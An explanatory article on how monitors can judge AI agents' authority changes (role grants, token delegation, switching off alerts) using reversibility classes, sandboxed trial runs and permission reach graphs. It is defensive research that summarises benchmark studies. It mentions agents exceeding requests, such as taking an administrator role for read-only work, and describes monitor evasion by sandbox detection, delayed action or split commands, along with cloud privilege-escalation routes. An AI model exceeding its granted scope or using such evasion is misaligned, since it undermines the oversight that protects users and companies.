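# Monitoring Consequential AI Agent Actions That Have No Monetary Amount

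## Agent actions that have no amount attached

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by calling tools. These tools let it run code, query databases, send messages and change settings in other systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions and not only to read. Companies that run agents often put a monitor in front of such tools. A monitor is a program or person that examines an agent's proposed or completed actions and decides whether to allow, flag, delay or block them.

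Banks have monitored payments for much longer than anyone has monitored AI agents, and their task is easier because every payment comes with an amount. Much of what an agent does has no amount attached. Giving a colleague access to a folder or connecting two accounts usually costs nothing at the time, and any harm may come months later through somebody else's action.

### What an amount does for a payment monitor

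The simplest use of an amount is as a threshold. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires banks and other payment firms to consider the amount of each payment when they look for fraud. They may skip strong authentication (requiring two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone) for online payments of up to €30, within limits on how many such payments can accumulate. For larger payments that look low-risk, the ceiling depends on the firm's fraud rate. A firm with a fraud rate on online card payments at or below 0.13% may exempt payments of up to €100, and one with a rate at or below 0.01% may exempt payments of up to €500.

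The same regulation also requires customers to pass strong authentication when they create or edit a list of trusted payees, with no exemption for small cases. Adding a payee moves no money, but later payments to that payee can go through without the check. The EU is revising its payment rules. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on the new texts on 29 October 2026 and that they were not yet law on 2 November.

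Fixed thresholds are easy to evade. *Graph Computing for Financial Crime and Fraud Detection* (Kurshan and Shen, 2021) gives the example of a rule that flags payments above $10,000, which fraudsters work out and stay below. A bank can make better use of the amount by multiplying it by the probability of fraud to get an expected loss. In *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020), the bank loses the amount if it misses a fraud, and pays a fixed cost if it investigates, whether or not the payment is fraudulent. If a €1,000 payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, letting it through costs €100 on average. Checking it might cost €10, so the bank should check it even though it is probably legitimate.

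In general the bank should investigate when

probability of fraud > cost of checking ÷ amount.

If a check costs €10, the alert threshold is 1% for a €1,000 payment and 50% for a €20 payment. The rule needs well-calibrated probabilities, meaning about one in ten of the payments scored at 10% are fraudulent. It also needs an amount above zero, because the formula divides by it.

Probability times amount is still too crude for a shop that cares about its customers. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system in production at Amazon that decides which orders to pass and which to send to investigators. They point out that a monitor using price times probability would hold up nearly every expensive order, including those of honest customers. Their rule adds the profit on a good order and the cost of annoying an honest buyer. It passes an order when the probability of fraud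 is below

(*vm* + *c* + *f*) ÷ (*v*(*m* + *d*) + *f*),

where *v* is the price, *m* the profit margin, *d* the share of the price lost to a missed fraud, *c* the cost of investigating and *f* the cost of friction with a wrongly delayed customer. Suppose the margin is 10%, the loss 90%, an investigation costs $10 and friction $20. A $50 order then passes below a 50% chance of fraud, and a $500 order below about 15%. However expensive the order, the limit never drops below 10%. All of this works because every term is in dollars, so the cost of an annoyed customer can go into the same sum as the cost of a stolen pair of shoes.

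Amounts also help banks decide which alerts to review first, since a fraud team can check only a small part of a bank's transactions. Vanderschueren and Verdonck (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, argue that sorting cases into "fraud" and "not fraud" ignores this limit. They trained a model to rank cases by expected profit given the number that staff can handle, and it achieved a higher expected profit than ordinary classification on a wide variety of data sets. In such a ranking, a €5,000 payment with a 4% chance of fraud (an expected loss of €200) can come ahead of a €300 payment with a 50% chance (an expected loss of €150).

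### Four kinds of action

In computer security, a principal is a person, a service account (an account that belongs to a program) or an agent that can hold permissions. A permission allows a principal to perform some operation on some resource, such as reading a billing table. A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator can assign together. An access token is a piece of data that a program sends with a request to show that it may act for a principal. In many systems, anyone with a copy of the token can use it.

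An authority change is an action that alters who can do what. A permission grant gives a principal a permission or a role. An account link lets one account sign in to, recover or act on another. A delegation passes some of a principal's authority to another principal, such as a sub-agent that an agent starts for part of a job. A configuration change alters how a system behaves, and can open up access, break a service or switch off a safeguard.

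One example can stand for all of these. A user asks an agent to let a reporting tool read the company's billing data. The agent could:

- grant the tool a read-only role on the billing data
- grant the tool a full administrator role, which includes reading the billing data along with everything else
- link the tool's outside account, held with the tool's vendor, to the company's account
- pass its own access token to a sub-agent and leave the setup to it
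- switch off an audit alert that is in the way of the connection

Any of these actions might put the billing figures the user wanted in the report, and none of them has a price. If a payment monitor treated them as payments of zero, each would have an expected loss of zero, and calculating the alert threshold would mean dividing by zero. The monitor would have no reason to review the administrator role before the read-only one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that the company's monitor blocked Claude from using a full administrator role when the request was for read-only billing access.

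The harm in these cases depends on what others do later. An administrator role does no damage while the reporting tool only reads bills, but an attacker who takes over the tool could do a great deal of damage with it. The account link makes the company's security depend partly on how well the vendor protects its logins. Turning off the alert causes no loss until someone misuses the account and nobody is notified.

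The token is a subtler case, because the sub-agent's requests will look valid. Surapani and colleagues stress that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the user's authority for a particular request. Security researchers call the resulting failure the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority to do something the original requester had no right to order.

Similarly, criminals who take over a bank account typically change its login and contact details before they drain it. Discovery can also be slow. Kurshan and Shen cite figures in which close to 58% of identity theft discoveries came more than four months after the theft, and about a quarter came more than two years after.

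A monitor's designers could invent an amount for a role grant by multiplying the estimated damage from the role's worst misuse by the chance of that misuse. But that chance depends less on the grant itself than on who holds the role, for how long, how well they protect it and which other safeguards are still running. If every administrator grant is assigned the same enormous worst case, the result is mostly a guess about a very small probability.

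### Errors and base rates

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags, and its miss rate (or false negative rate) is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both for a monitor that checks the actions of the company's coding agent. The false positive rate was 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees. The miss rate was 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, but this is a rough estimate because there were so few cases.

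The share of alarms that are real depends on both the monitor's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are harmful. Suppose the base rate is one in 1,000 and the monitor has the error rates above. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches about 83 of them. It also flags about 400 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in six is real. If the base rate is one in 10,000, about one alarm in fifty is real.

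A bank with that many alarms can start with the largest expected losses, but a team with as many alarms about permission grants has no obvious way to choose which to review first.

### Counts, levels and scores

Designers of agent monitors have tried several substitutes for an amount, including counts. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that takes explicit limits from the user's request, such as at most $200 per transfer or at most three emails. It adds limits learned from similar past tasks: the total number of tool calls, the number of calls that write or execute something, and the amount of text the model processes. By default, each learned limit is the 95th percentile of harmless past runs. If the agent exceeds a limit, the monitor holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider.

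On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents across 14 domains, RATION cut the share of attacks that reached their goal from 38.7% to 16.5%. Counting calls suits harm that builds up, such as a planted instruction that makes an agent restart the same service repeatedly. It does much less for a single authority change, because a read-only grant and an administrator grant each add one to the count of write calls. RATION can also restrict a tool call to particular values, which would separate the two grants, but only if the user's request makes clear which role is acceptable.

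Another substitute is a set of ordered levels. *AgentTrust* (2026) rates each action's risk as none, low, medium, high or critical, and allows the action, allows it with a warning, blocks it or sends it for review. A monitor can use this ordinal scale to put a critical action ahead of a medium one, but the distances between the levels are unknown. It therefore cannot work out whether a 10% chance of critical harm is worse than a 60% chance of medium harm, a comparison that would be easy if both harms were measured in euros.

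The third substitute is a numerical score from a language model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used this method on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers using Claude's public API. Claude rated each call's risk from 1 (no consequences if something went wrong) to 10 (substantial harm was possible). It also rated autonomy from 1 (following explicit human instructions) to 10 (operating independently). The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each.

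Most calls were low-risk. Claude classified only 0.8% of them as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. About 80% of all calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Manual checks showed that Claude often reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%.

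The scores are rough. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each level, relied on Claude's general judgement, and treats the results as useful for comparing actions but not as precise measurements. A 6 is therefore not twice as risky as a 3. Even some comparisons look odd. A cluster of autonomous cryptocurrency trades averaged 2.2 for risk, while a cluster for giving out fire safety information and responding to fires averaged 3.6. The researchers could not read the underlying calls because of privacy rules, and they could not separate real use from tests. Several of the riskiest clusters were probably security evaluations, including one for planting backdoors to steal access keys (6.0 for risk, 8.0 for autonomy).

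A more basic problem for authority changes is that the researchers had no reliable way to link separate requests into one session, although Claude could see the instructions and conversation that led up to a call. If an agent grants an administrator role in March and the holder uses it to delete a database in April, such data would show two unrelated calls. The grant might well count as reversible, because someone can revoke it. The 0.8% is therefore weak evidence about how often a change of authority ends in lasting harm.

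### What a monitor has to find out

Without an amount, a monitor has to judge an action on several factors. It must first establish which principal gains or loses which permission, and on which resource. For the reporting tool, that means reading what the role contains, since a name like "billing integration" could cover almost anything. It must also establish whether the change can be undone, by whom and until when. Revoking a role is quick, but it does not retrieve data that somebody has already copied.

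The monitor must also consider what the change makes possible. An administrator role may let the tool grant itself further roles, and a sub-agent with a token may pass it on again. Another check is whether the user asked for the change. The user wanted the tool to read billing data, and only the read-only role clearly stays within that request. Finally, the monitor should use past cases to judge which changes tend to come before harm. A monitor for agents has much less evidence of this kind than a bank does. Anthropic's test set, for example, has only 52 real cases, and much of the relevant experience comes from fraud and from people misusing their access at work.

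## What an action would change and whether it can be undone

When an agent sends a call, types a command or clicks a button, a monitor has to work out what will happen. Suppose the agent in the billing example calls a tool named "add_member" with three arguments (input values): the reporting tool's account, the role "billing integration" and the company's cloud account. The effect is a new entry in the cloud provider's permission table, along with everything the reporting tool can do because of it. A monitor can work out the effect by reading the arguments, relying on a label that came with the tool, using a language model to predict it, or running the action in a safe copy of the system first.

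### Reading the call and its labels

Reading an action's arguments takes little effort and works well when they describe the whole change. A file edit contains the new text. A role grant usually names the role, its new holder and the resource, so a monitor that can look up the role's permissions can determine which ones the new holder gains.

Shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system, are much harder to read. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks a coding agent to delete old build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes the standard command, "make clean && make", but what this deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. In one workspace the command removes only the build folder, and in another it removes the source code and the project's whole version history. A monitor that reads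 only the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

A database query that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, can call a function that does something else. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), who wrote rules that classify tool calls by their arguments in *Can You Undo It?*, warn against assuming that such a query is harmless.

Tool labels save the monitor some of this work. Many agent tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to language models, which lets developers mark a tool as read-only, as destructive or as interacting with outside systems. The standard warns against trusting these labels unless they come from a trusted source, since a malicious developer can mark any tool as read-only.

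Hints written in good faith also leave out information. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and classified each one by how hard its effects are to undo. They could translate the tools' own hints into the same classes for 481 tools, and the hint-based class differed from the registry's for 118 of them (24.5%). The hint-based class was more cautious for 85 tools and less cautious for 33. A monitor that used the hints to decide when to ask for approval would ask about 41 tools that a registry-based monitor would allow, and would allow 20 that the registry-based monitor would stop.

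The registry's classes are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance, so the 24.5% measures how often the hints and the registry disagreed, and is little evidence of which was wrong. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the hints cannot express that an action cannot be undone exactly but can be made up for. All 13 comparable tools in that class therefore counted as mismatches.

### Asking a model to predict the outcome

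Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, tested how well language models can predict the consequences of a click. Trained annotators explored 193 real websites and labelled 4,939 actions with one of three risk levels:

- Safe actions have trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as typing a review without submitting it.
- Low-risk actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as logging out or adding an item to a cart.
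- High-risk actions have significant or irreversible effects, and may affect other people or carry legal, financial or ethical risks. Examples are sending an email, posting a public review and deleting an account.

Without extra training, the leading models of the time chose the right level in less than 60% of cases and recognised less than 60% of the high-risk actions. The researchers then fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on part of the labelled data. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions it recognised from 20% to 76%. It recognised 90% of high-risk actions on new websites of kinds it had seen in training, but only 67% on social media and entertainment sites, which were absent from its training. A monitor would probably also miss more high-risk actions on a company's unusual in-house admin page.

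Many of the errors occurred because models judged a button by its wording. For instance, they rated "Checkout" as high-risk, although clicking it often just opens another page. A "Share" button could cause the same confusion because it opens a menu on some sites and immediately gives someone access on others.

These results date from July 2025, and newer models have since replaced those tested. More recent evaluations use different data, so comparing scores doesn't directly measure progress, but the newer results are not reassuring. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a monitor built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 48% of unsafe actions. A more elaborate monitor built on the same model caught only 21%.

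One reason may be that a correct prediction can still leave out important information. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to install a software update. A model correctly predicts that the update will install but doesn't mention that it comes from an unverified source. Human judges found 86.1% of 3,000 such predictions from ten open models plausible. But in the unsafe cases, the same models reported only 23% to 38% of the evidence that should have settled the decision.

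Hu and colleagues also asked models to choose between carrying out an action, asking the user and blocking it. On 300 cases, GPT-5.6 would have carried out 11% of the actions that it should have asked about or blocked, and Claude Opus 4.8 13%. When the right choice was to ask, GPT-5.6 did so 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 5%. The models ran with different settings, so these results are a poor basis for ranking them.

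Combining the scores of two small fine-tuned models worked far better, raising average accuracy across the three choices to about 95%. But on a group of 160 cases about transactions and permissions, which includes unauthorised access grants, the combined system was no better than chance at separating actions to query from actions to block. This is discouraging for using a general-purpose predictor on authority changes.

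Later harm is even harder to predict. The monitor in *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model for short-term and long-term risks before each action, including long-term risks such as storing a password in plain text. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this general approach by giving seven models the beginning of a recorded run and asking whether the next action, or one up to six actions ahead, would be risky. Several models caught a much smaller share of the risky actions when predicting beyond the next action. Their overall accuracy barely changed, because most actions are harmless and a model scores well by calling them harmless. Six actions also span very little time compared with the months that may pass between a role grant and its misuse.

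Zhao and colleagues then used the predictions to block actions. On office-style tasks, the safety score of an agent running on GPT-5.6-Terra rose from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100, while its task completion score fell from 89.8 to 85.2. Checking every action on these tasks required processing about six times as much text as running without predictions. On simulated household tasks, only some agents became safer.

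In another test, the researchers replaced the explanations in the predictions with irrelevant text. One agent's safety score rose by a further 3.5 points, and its task completion score fell by 10.5 points. Part of the benefit seems to have come from interrupting the agent, whatever the prediction was.

### Running the command first

Wu and colleagues' own system, CAPER, runs each shell command before anyone approves it:

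1. CAPER takes a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment with its own files and, in this case, no network access.
2. It runs the command inside the container and records which files the command reads and changes, which connections it attempts and what it prints. The agent sees none of this yet.
3. It boils the record down to a short report. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record.
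4. A language model compares the report with the user's request and decides whether to allow the command.
5. If the model allows it, CAPER keeps the changes and shows the agent the output. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason, so that it can try something safer.

With the dangerous Makefile, the report would list the deleted source files, and the model could see that nobody had asked for that.

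The researchers tested CAPER on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 coding tasks, each of which can go wrong in a particular way, such as leaking a password or deleting data. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task also has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe version is always a false positive.

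CAPER was compared with six other systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. CARE applies fixed rules to the command and refers unclear cases to a language model. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and Qwen3Guard are models that judge the text of requests and actions. YoloFS lets the command run, shows the agent what changed and leaves it to the agent to undo any damage.

| System | Harmful outcomes on SABER | Harmful outcomes on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
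|---|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% (blocked nothing) |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Each system attempted each task once, so small differences mean little, but CAPER's lead is large. The systems that judge text could not tell a dangerous task from its safe counterpart, because the two differ only in code those systems never read. YoloFS did well at limiting file damage, but on SABER it did slightly worse than no approval at all. The researchers attribute this to leaked credentials, which an agent cannot take back after noticing the mistake.

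The most useful comparison is between observing a command's effects and predicting them. Wu and colleagues gave the same approving model a prediction of each command's effects, made by a model that could read the files the command referred to. Harmful outcomes on YoloFS-Ext fell to 3.9%, lower than with CAPER's observations, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, compared with 1.0% when it was given observed effects. The predictions rarely settled whether a command was safe, and the approver tended to block commands when this was unclear.

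A trial run shows only what a command did once, under the conditions in the container. An attacker could evade it with a tool that detects the sandbox and does no harm there, with a tool that waits a week before acting, or by splitting the damage over several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts in these ways.

### Actions in remote services

A local sandbox also cannot simulate granting a permission in a remote service. The permission table is on the provider's servers, so running the command in a container without a network connection shows only that it tried to contact them. If the container has a connection, the grant takes effect, and restoring the container's files does not revoke it.

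Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic through a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder answer. The monitor then has the exact request but still has to work out what the provider would have done with it. That depends on which permissions the role includes, which groups the account belongs to and which company-wide rules override the grant. A local copy of the agent's files contains none of this.

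Some services let customers test a request in advance with a dry run, which sends the request with an instruction not to carry it out. On Amazon's EC2 service, which rents out virtual computers, a dry run only checks whether the caller has permission to make the request. Before making any changes, Terraform, a program that manages cloud resources from text files, can print a plan of everything it would create, change or delete.

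Policy simulators test access permissions. Amazon's simulator checks whether particular requests would succeed under a set of access policies, without making the requests. Google Cloud's simulator replays recent access attempts under a proposed policy change and lists those whose result would differ.

In the billing example, testing a list of dangerous requests could reveal that the "billing integration" role lets the reporting tool delete databases. Replaying past attempts would be less helpful, because a newly connected tool has none. A simulator can also differ from the live service if it leaves out some kinds of rule. It can show what the tool would be able to do, but it can't predict how the vendor, or somebody who breaks into the vendor's systems, will choose to use the role.

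### Classes of reversibility

If a monitor cannot be sure what an action will lead to, it helps to know whether someone could undo it. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

- A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The principal that acted can already write the earlier state back without help from another person.
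- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may satisfy the first condition and neither of the others. Waghmare and Sufi use the conditions to define the second of five classes:

| Class | What it covers | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent. | Act freely. |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold. | Act, then notify the user. |
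| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable substitute for the earlier state, at a limited and known cost. | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance. |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or open-ended effort. The class also takes in changes to access, credentials, availability and physical things. | Ask every time. |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses information, destroys something for good or has other effects that nobody can recall or make up for. | Never act without authorisation. |

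An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect. An unknown tool goes into R4 unless its labels come from a trusted source.

Granting a role would normally be R3 because it changes access, so it is sensible for a monitor to ask about it. But R3 covers both read-only and administrator roles. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 includes some actions because they are hard to reverse and others because of their subject. The classes therefore help a monitor decide whether to pause on a grant, but do little to show which of two grants deserves more attention.

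*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar scheme to study what happens when users change their minds halfway through a task. It sorts actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that can only be compensated for, and those that are irreversible. It also distinguishes the agent's context (the text it is working from) from the state of the world. A developer can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but that does not recall emails the agent has already sent. Once an action conflicts with what the user now wants, better planning cannot remove the burden of compensating for it.

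Zhai and colleagues summarise a task by its reversibility ratio, the share of the available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. If six of an agent's eight tools are of these kinds, the ratio is 0.75. The ratio is easy to calculate before a task begins, but it doesn't reflect how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with a ratio of 0.75 may spend a whole task reading files or use an irreversible tool twenty times.

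A monitor can search for a way to undo an action instead of assigning it a reversibility class in advance. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for a sequence of calls that would reverse the proposed ones. An exact inverse keeps its full weight, while a compensating action loses a share of it, so a weight of 1 with a 20% loss becomes 0.8. An inverse with a limit counts only while the limit holds. Irreversible consumption and effects on outside systems score 0. POLAR blocks calls that score below a threshold. The search is more informative than a fixed label, although the scores still depend on weights that somebody chose.

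### How well people and monitors apply the classes

Most tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry look harmless. Of the 536 tools, 333 are in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. To check these draft ratings, Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Only 75 of his ratings (51%) matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, so the match rate is a poor guide to the registry as a whole, and Sufi, as a co-author, was not an independent judge. Still, the low agreement suggests that the definitions leave a lot of room for interpretation. The disagreements included whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it.

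In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2025) worked with 12 experts to classify the effects of actions in phone apps. Their ten categories include effects on the user, effects on other people and how long an effect lasts. Another category is reversibility, and a separate one covers the side effects of reversing an action. For example, a cancelled order may still leave confirmation emails behind. The reversibility category also covers changes over time. A user may be able to retract a message only within two minutes, and an order is easier to cancel before it ships than after.

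When two trained annotators applied the taxonomy, they agreed on an action's overall impact 95.0% of the time but on its reversibility only 55.5% of the time. People seem to agree more easily on whether an action needs supervision than on how someone would undo it. The best model in the study, a version of GPT-4, matched the human rating of overall impact 58% of the time. Models often overrated small actions, and one rated clearing an already empty calculator history as significant. The researchers left lasting and delayed effects, which matter most for authority changes, out of the model test because their recordings contained too few of them.

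Waghmare and Sufi also tested undoing actions and found that the result depended on circumstances that a label leaves out. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited another paragraph. Restoring the copy from before the agent's edit erased the colleague's work in all four test files. A merge that removed only the agent's change kept the colleague's paragraph, but when both had edited the same line, the merge had to stop and leave the file unchanged. In another experiment, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

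The classes were tested as a monitor on 2,158 recorded agent runs by marking the points where the monitor would have asked for approval. The runs came from AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads, and tau-squared-bench, which simulates customer service. To catch leaks, the monitor also counted every call that could send data out as R4 once the agent had read any data, unless the destination was on an approved list.

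The researchers could tie a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs. The class-based monitor would have asked for approval before that action in all 29, while a simpler monitor that asked before anything but reading would have done so in 18. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the class-based monitor would have asked 1,904 times and the simpler one 1,895 times.

This apparently large gain for nine extra questions depends entirely on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. When the researchers counted such visits as ordinary reading, the class-based monitor also fell to 18. They left out another 18 successful attacks because they could not link them to a single action. All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers did not rerun the agents to see what they or their users would do after a pause. Both monitors also asked enough questions to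 be tiring. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a question from the class-based monitor.

### Measuring lost options

An older line of research measures irreversibility on a continuous scale. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted agents in simple simulated worlds to avoid needless damage without a list of everything they must not break. Penalising an agent whenever it can no longer return to an earlier state is one option, but the penalty is then the same for breaking one vase as for a hundred.

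Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how many options an action closes off. It compares the current state, *a*, with a baseline state, *b*, such as the one the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

*d* = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ max(*R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*a*, *s*), 0).

The sum runs over all *N* possible states *s* of the world. *R*(*x*, *y*) is the reachability of state *y* from state *x*, from 0 if the agent cannot get there to 1 if it is already there. In the simplest version, any state the agent can certainly get to has a reachability of 1. If a world has ten states, all reachable from the baseline, an action that puts one of them out of reach scores 0.1 and one that puts six out of reach scores 0.6. In another version, reachability shrinks with distance, so an action that makes a state harder to reach also counts as a partial loss. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a state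 three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

A penalty for side effects depends on the baseline against which changes are measured. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes that other people make and may try to stop them. In one test world, it takes a dish off a sushi conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. For example, it rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects the reward and then puts the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not acted. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that step.

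This baseline can miss delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the next step. By the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too, so the agent never gets a penalty. The solution is to simulate and compare two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then stays idle, and one in which it stays idle throughout.

A permission grant resembles the vase on the belt because the damage comes later, while the agent does nothing. But a company cannot list every possible state of its cloud account, and the two simulated futures would have to include what the role's new holder will do.

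The formula also counts only losses. When an agent grants someone an administrator role, that person gains new options, but the agent may lose nothing as long as it can revoke the role. The score could stay at zero until the holder does something irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a related measure, attainable utility, which counts gains as well as losses, but only in what the agent itself can achieve. A monitor assessing such a grant needs to look at what the new holder gains.

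### Revoking a role

Suppose the agent gives the reporting tool the administrator role on Monday and the company revokes it on Friday. The permission table may now look exactly as it did on Sunday. What else is left depends on how the tool used the role during the week:

- The vendor keeps any data that the tool read or copied.
- Roles that the tool gave to other accounts may still be in force.
- Access keys that it created, or tokens that it obtained before Friday, may continue to work.
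- Any settings it changed stay changed, including alerts it switched off.

Only the first of these would normally apply to the read-only role. Revoking the role on Friday would leave the vendor with a week of billing figures, which may be what the user wanted it to have.

Of the three conditions for exact restoration, a record of the earlier state is usually the easiest to meet, because a company can save its list of permissions before granting a role. The second condition is that the agent can restore that list, which it may be unable to do. Some systems let a principal grant a role but not revoke one, and a new administrator could remove the agent's own access. The third condition, that no outsider has acted on the change, fails as soon as the vendor's tool uses the role. Revoking the role can fully undo the grant until then, but after that it can only prevent further use, and someone has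 to trace and repair the effects of the earlier use separately.

Restoring Sunday's whole permission table could erase legitimate grants that other administrators made during the week, just as restoring an old copy of a shared file could erase other people's edits. To remove only the grants that trace back to the reporting tool, the company needs a record of who granted what to whom. Waghmare and Sufi's experiments covered files, databases, version control and browser drafts, but not the revocation of access, so how often such a clean-up succeeds is an open question.

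A monitor can at least collect what a clean-up would need. When it allows an agent to grant a role, it can save the earlier permissions and record who can revoke the role. Before it treats a revocation as a full undo, it can check the logs for any use of the role. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a similar interface for agents that operate apps. Before the user rolls back a task, the interface shows which steps it can reverse and marks the effects it can't automatically compensate for.

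Current tests give agents little reason to learn such habits. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, notes that none of the agent-action benchmarks it reviews scores whether an agent recorded how to roll back an action. An agent that grants the administrator role without recording how to withdraw it can still get full marks if it delivers the billing report.

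## Permission grants: what becomes reachable, and for how long

Granting the reporting tool a read-only role falls into the same reversibility class as granting it an administrator role. A monitor can tell the two grants apart by working out what each role would let the tool do, including through any further permissions the role lets it acquire.

### Reach and reach gain

A principal's reach is the set of operations it can carry out on particular resources, using permissions it already has or can get through steps the system allows. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly recommends starting an assessment of an agent with the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact.

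Permissions that lead to other permissions make reach hard to judge by eye. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, reviewed more than 14,000 operations in Amazon's cloud and identified five ways for a principal to gain permissions:

- Request: it attaches a policy (a list of permissions) to an account, possibly its own.
- Delegation: it gets another service to pass permissions on, for instance by editing a deployment template that sets a program's role.
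- Inheritance: it joins a group or takes on a role that already has the permissions.
- Code execution: it changes code that runs under a more powerful account.
- Credential takeover: it creates an access key or resets the login for another account.

The operations were condensed into 219 templates, each describing how permissions can pass from one kind of account, role or service to another. Delegation accounts for 149 templates and inheritance for only six. These counts don't show how often attackers use each route, but a monitor that checks only group and role membership would miss many of the routes.

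A monitor can calculate reach by drawing principals, roles and resources as the nodes of a graph, with arrows for who holds what. It then works outwards:

1. List the permissions that each principal holds directly.
2. Add the permissions that come with its groups and roles.
3. Use every permission that can open a new route, such as assigning a role or creating a key, and add whatever comes through it.
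4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a whole round adds nothing new.

If the list of principals is fixed and the steps only add permissions, the procedure must end, because the number of permissions it can add is finite.

The monitor also has to decide whose steps to include. A company's head administrator can give anybody any permission. If the calculation included the administrator's steps, every account could already reach everything, and no grant would ever add to anyone's reach. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman raised this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They suggest testing whether a right is safe to grant by deleting the giver from the model, along with anyone else the giver trusts not to pass the right on. In the billing example, the monitor would leave out the agent and the company's administrators and keep the reporting tool.

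The reach gain of a grant is then a difference between two sets:

reach gain = everything the remaining principals can reach after the grant − everything they could reach before it.

Each item in the set names a principal, an operation and a resource, such as "the reporting tool can delete the payroll table".

### The two roles compared

Suppose the company's cloud account holds four data stores: billing, customers, payroll and backups. A principal with the right permissions can read, change or delete each one, which makes 12 operations. The reporting tool starts with no access. A contractor who maintains the tool can replace its code, and can also read the customer data for another job.

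The read-only role gives the tool read access to billing data alone. The administrator role allows all three operations on billing, customers and payroll, and lets its holder assign roles. It does not cover backups, which have their own role.

With the read-only role, the tool can read the billing figures. The contractor can then get them too, by changing the tool's code to send out a copy. With the administrator role, the tool can perform nine operations immediately and can assign itself the backup role to get the other three. The contractor can carry out all 12 through the tool, including reading customer data, which they could already do.

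| | Before | With the read-only role | With the administrator role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations the tool can reach | 0 | 1 | 12 |
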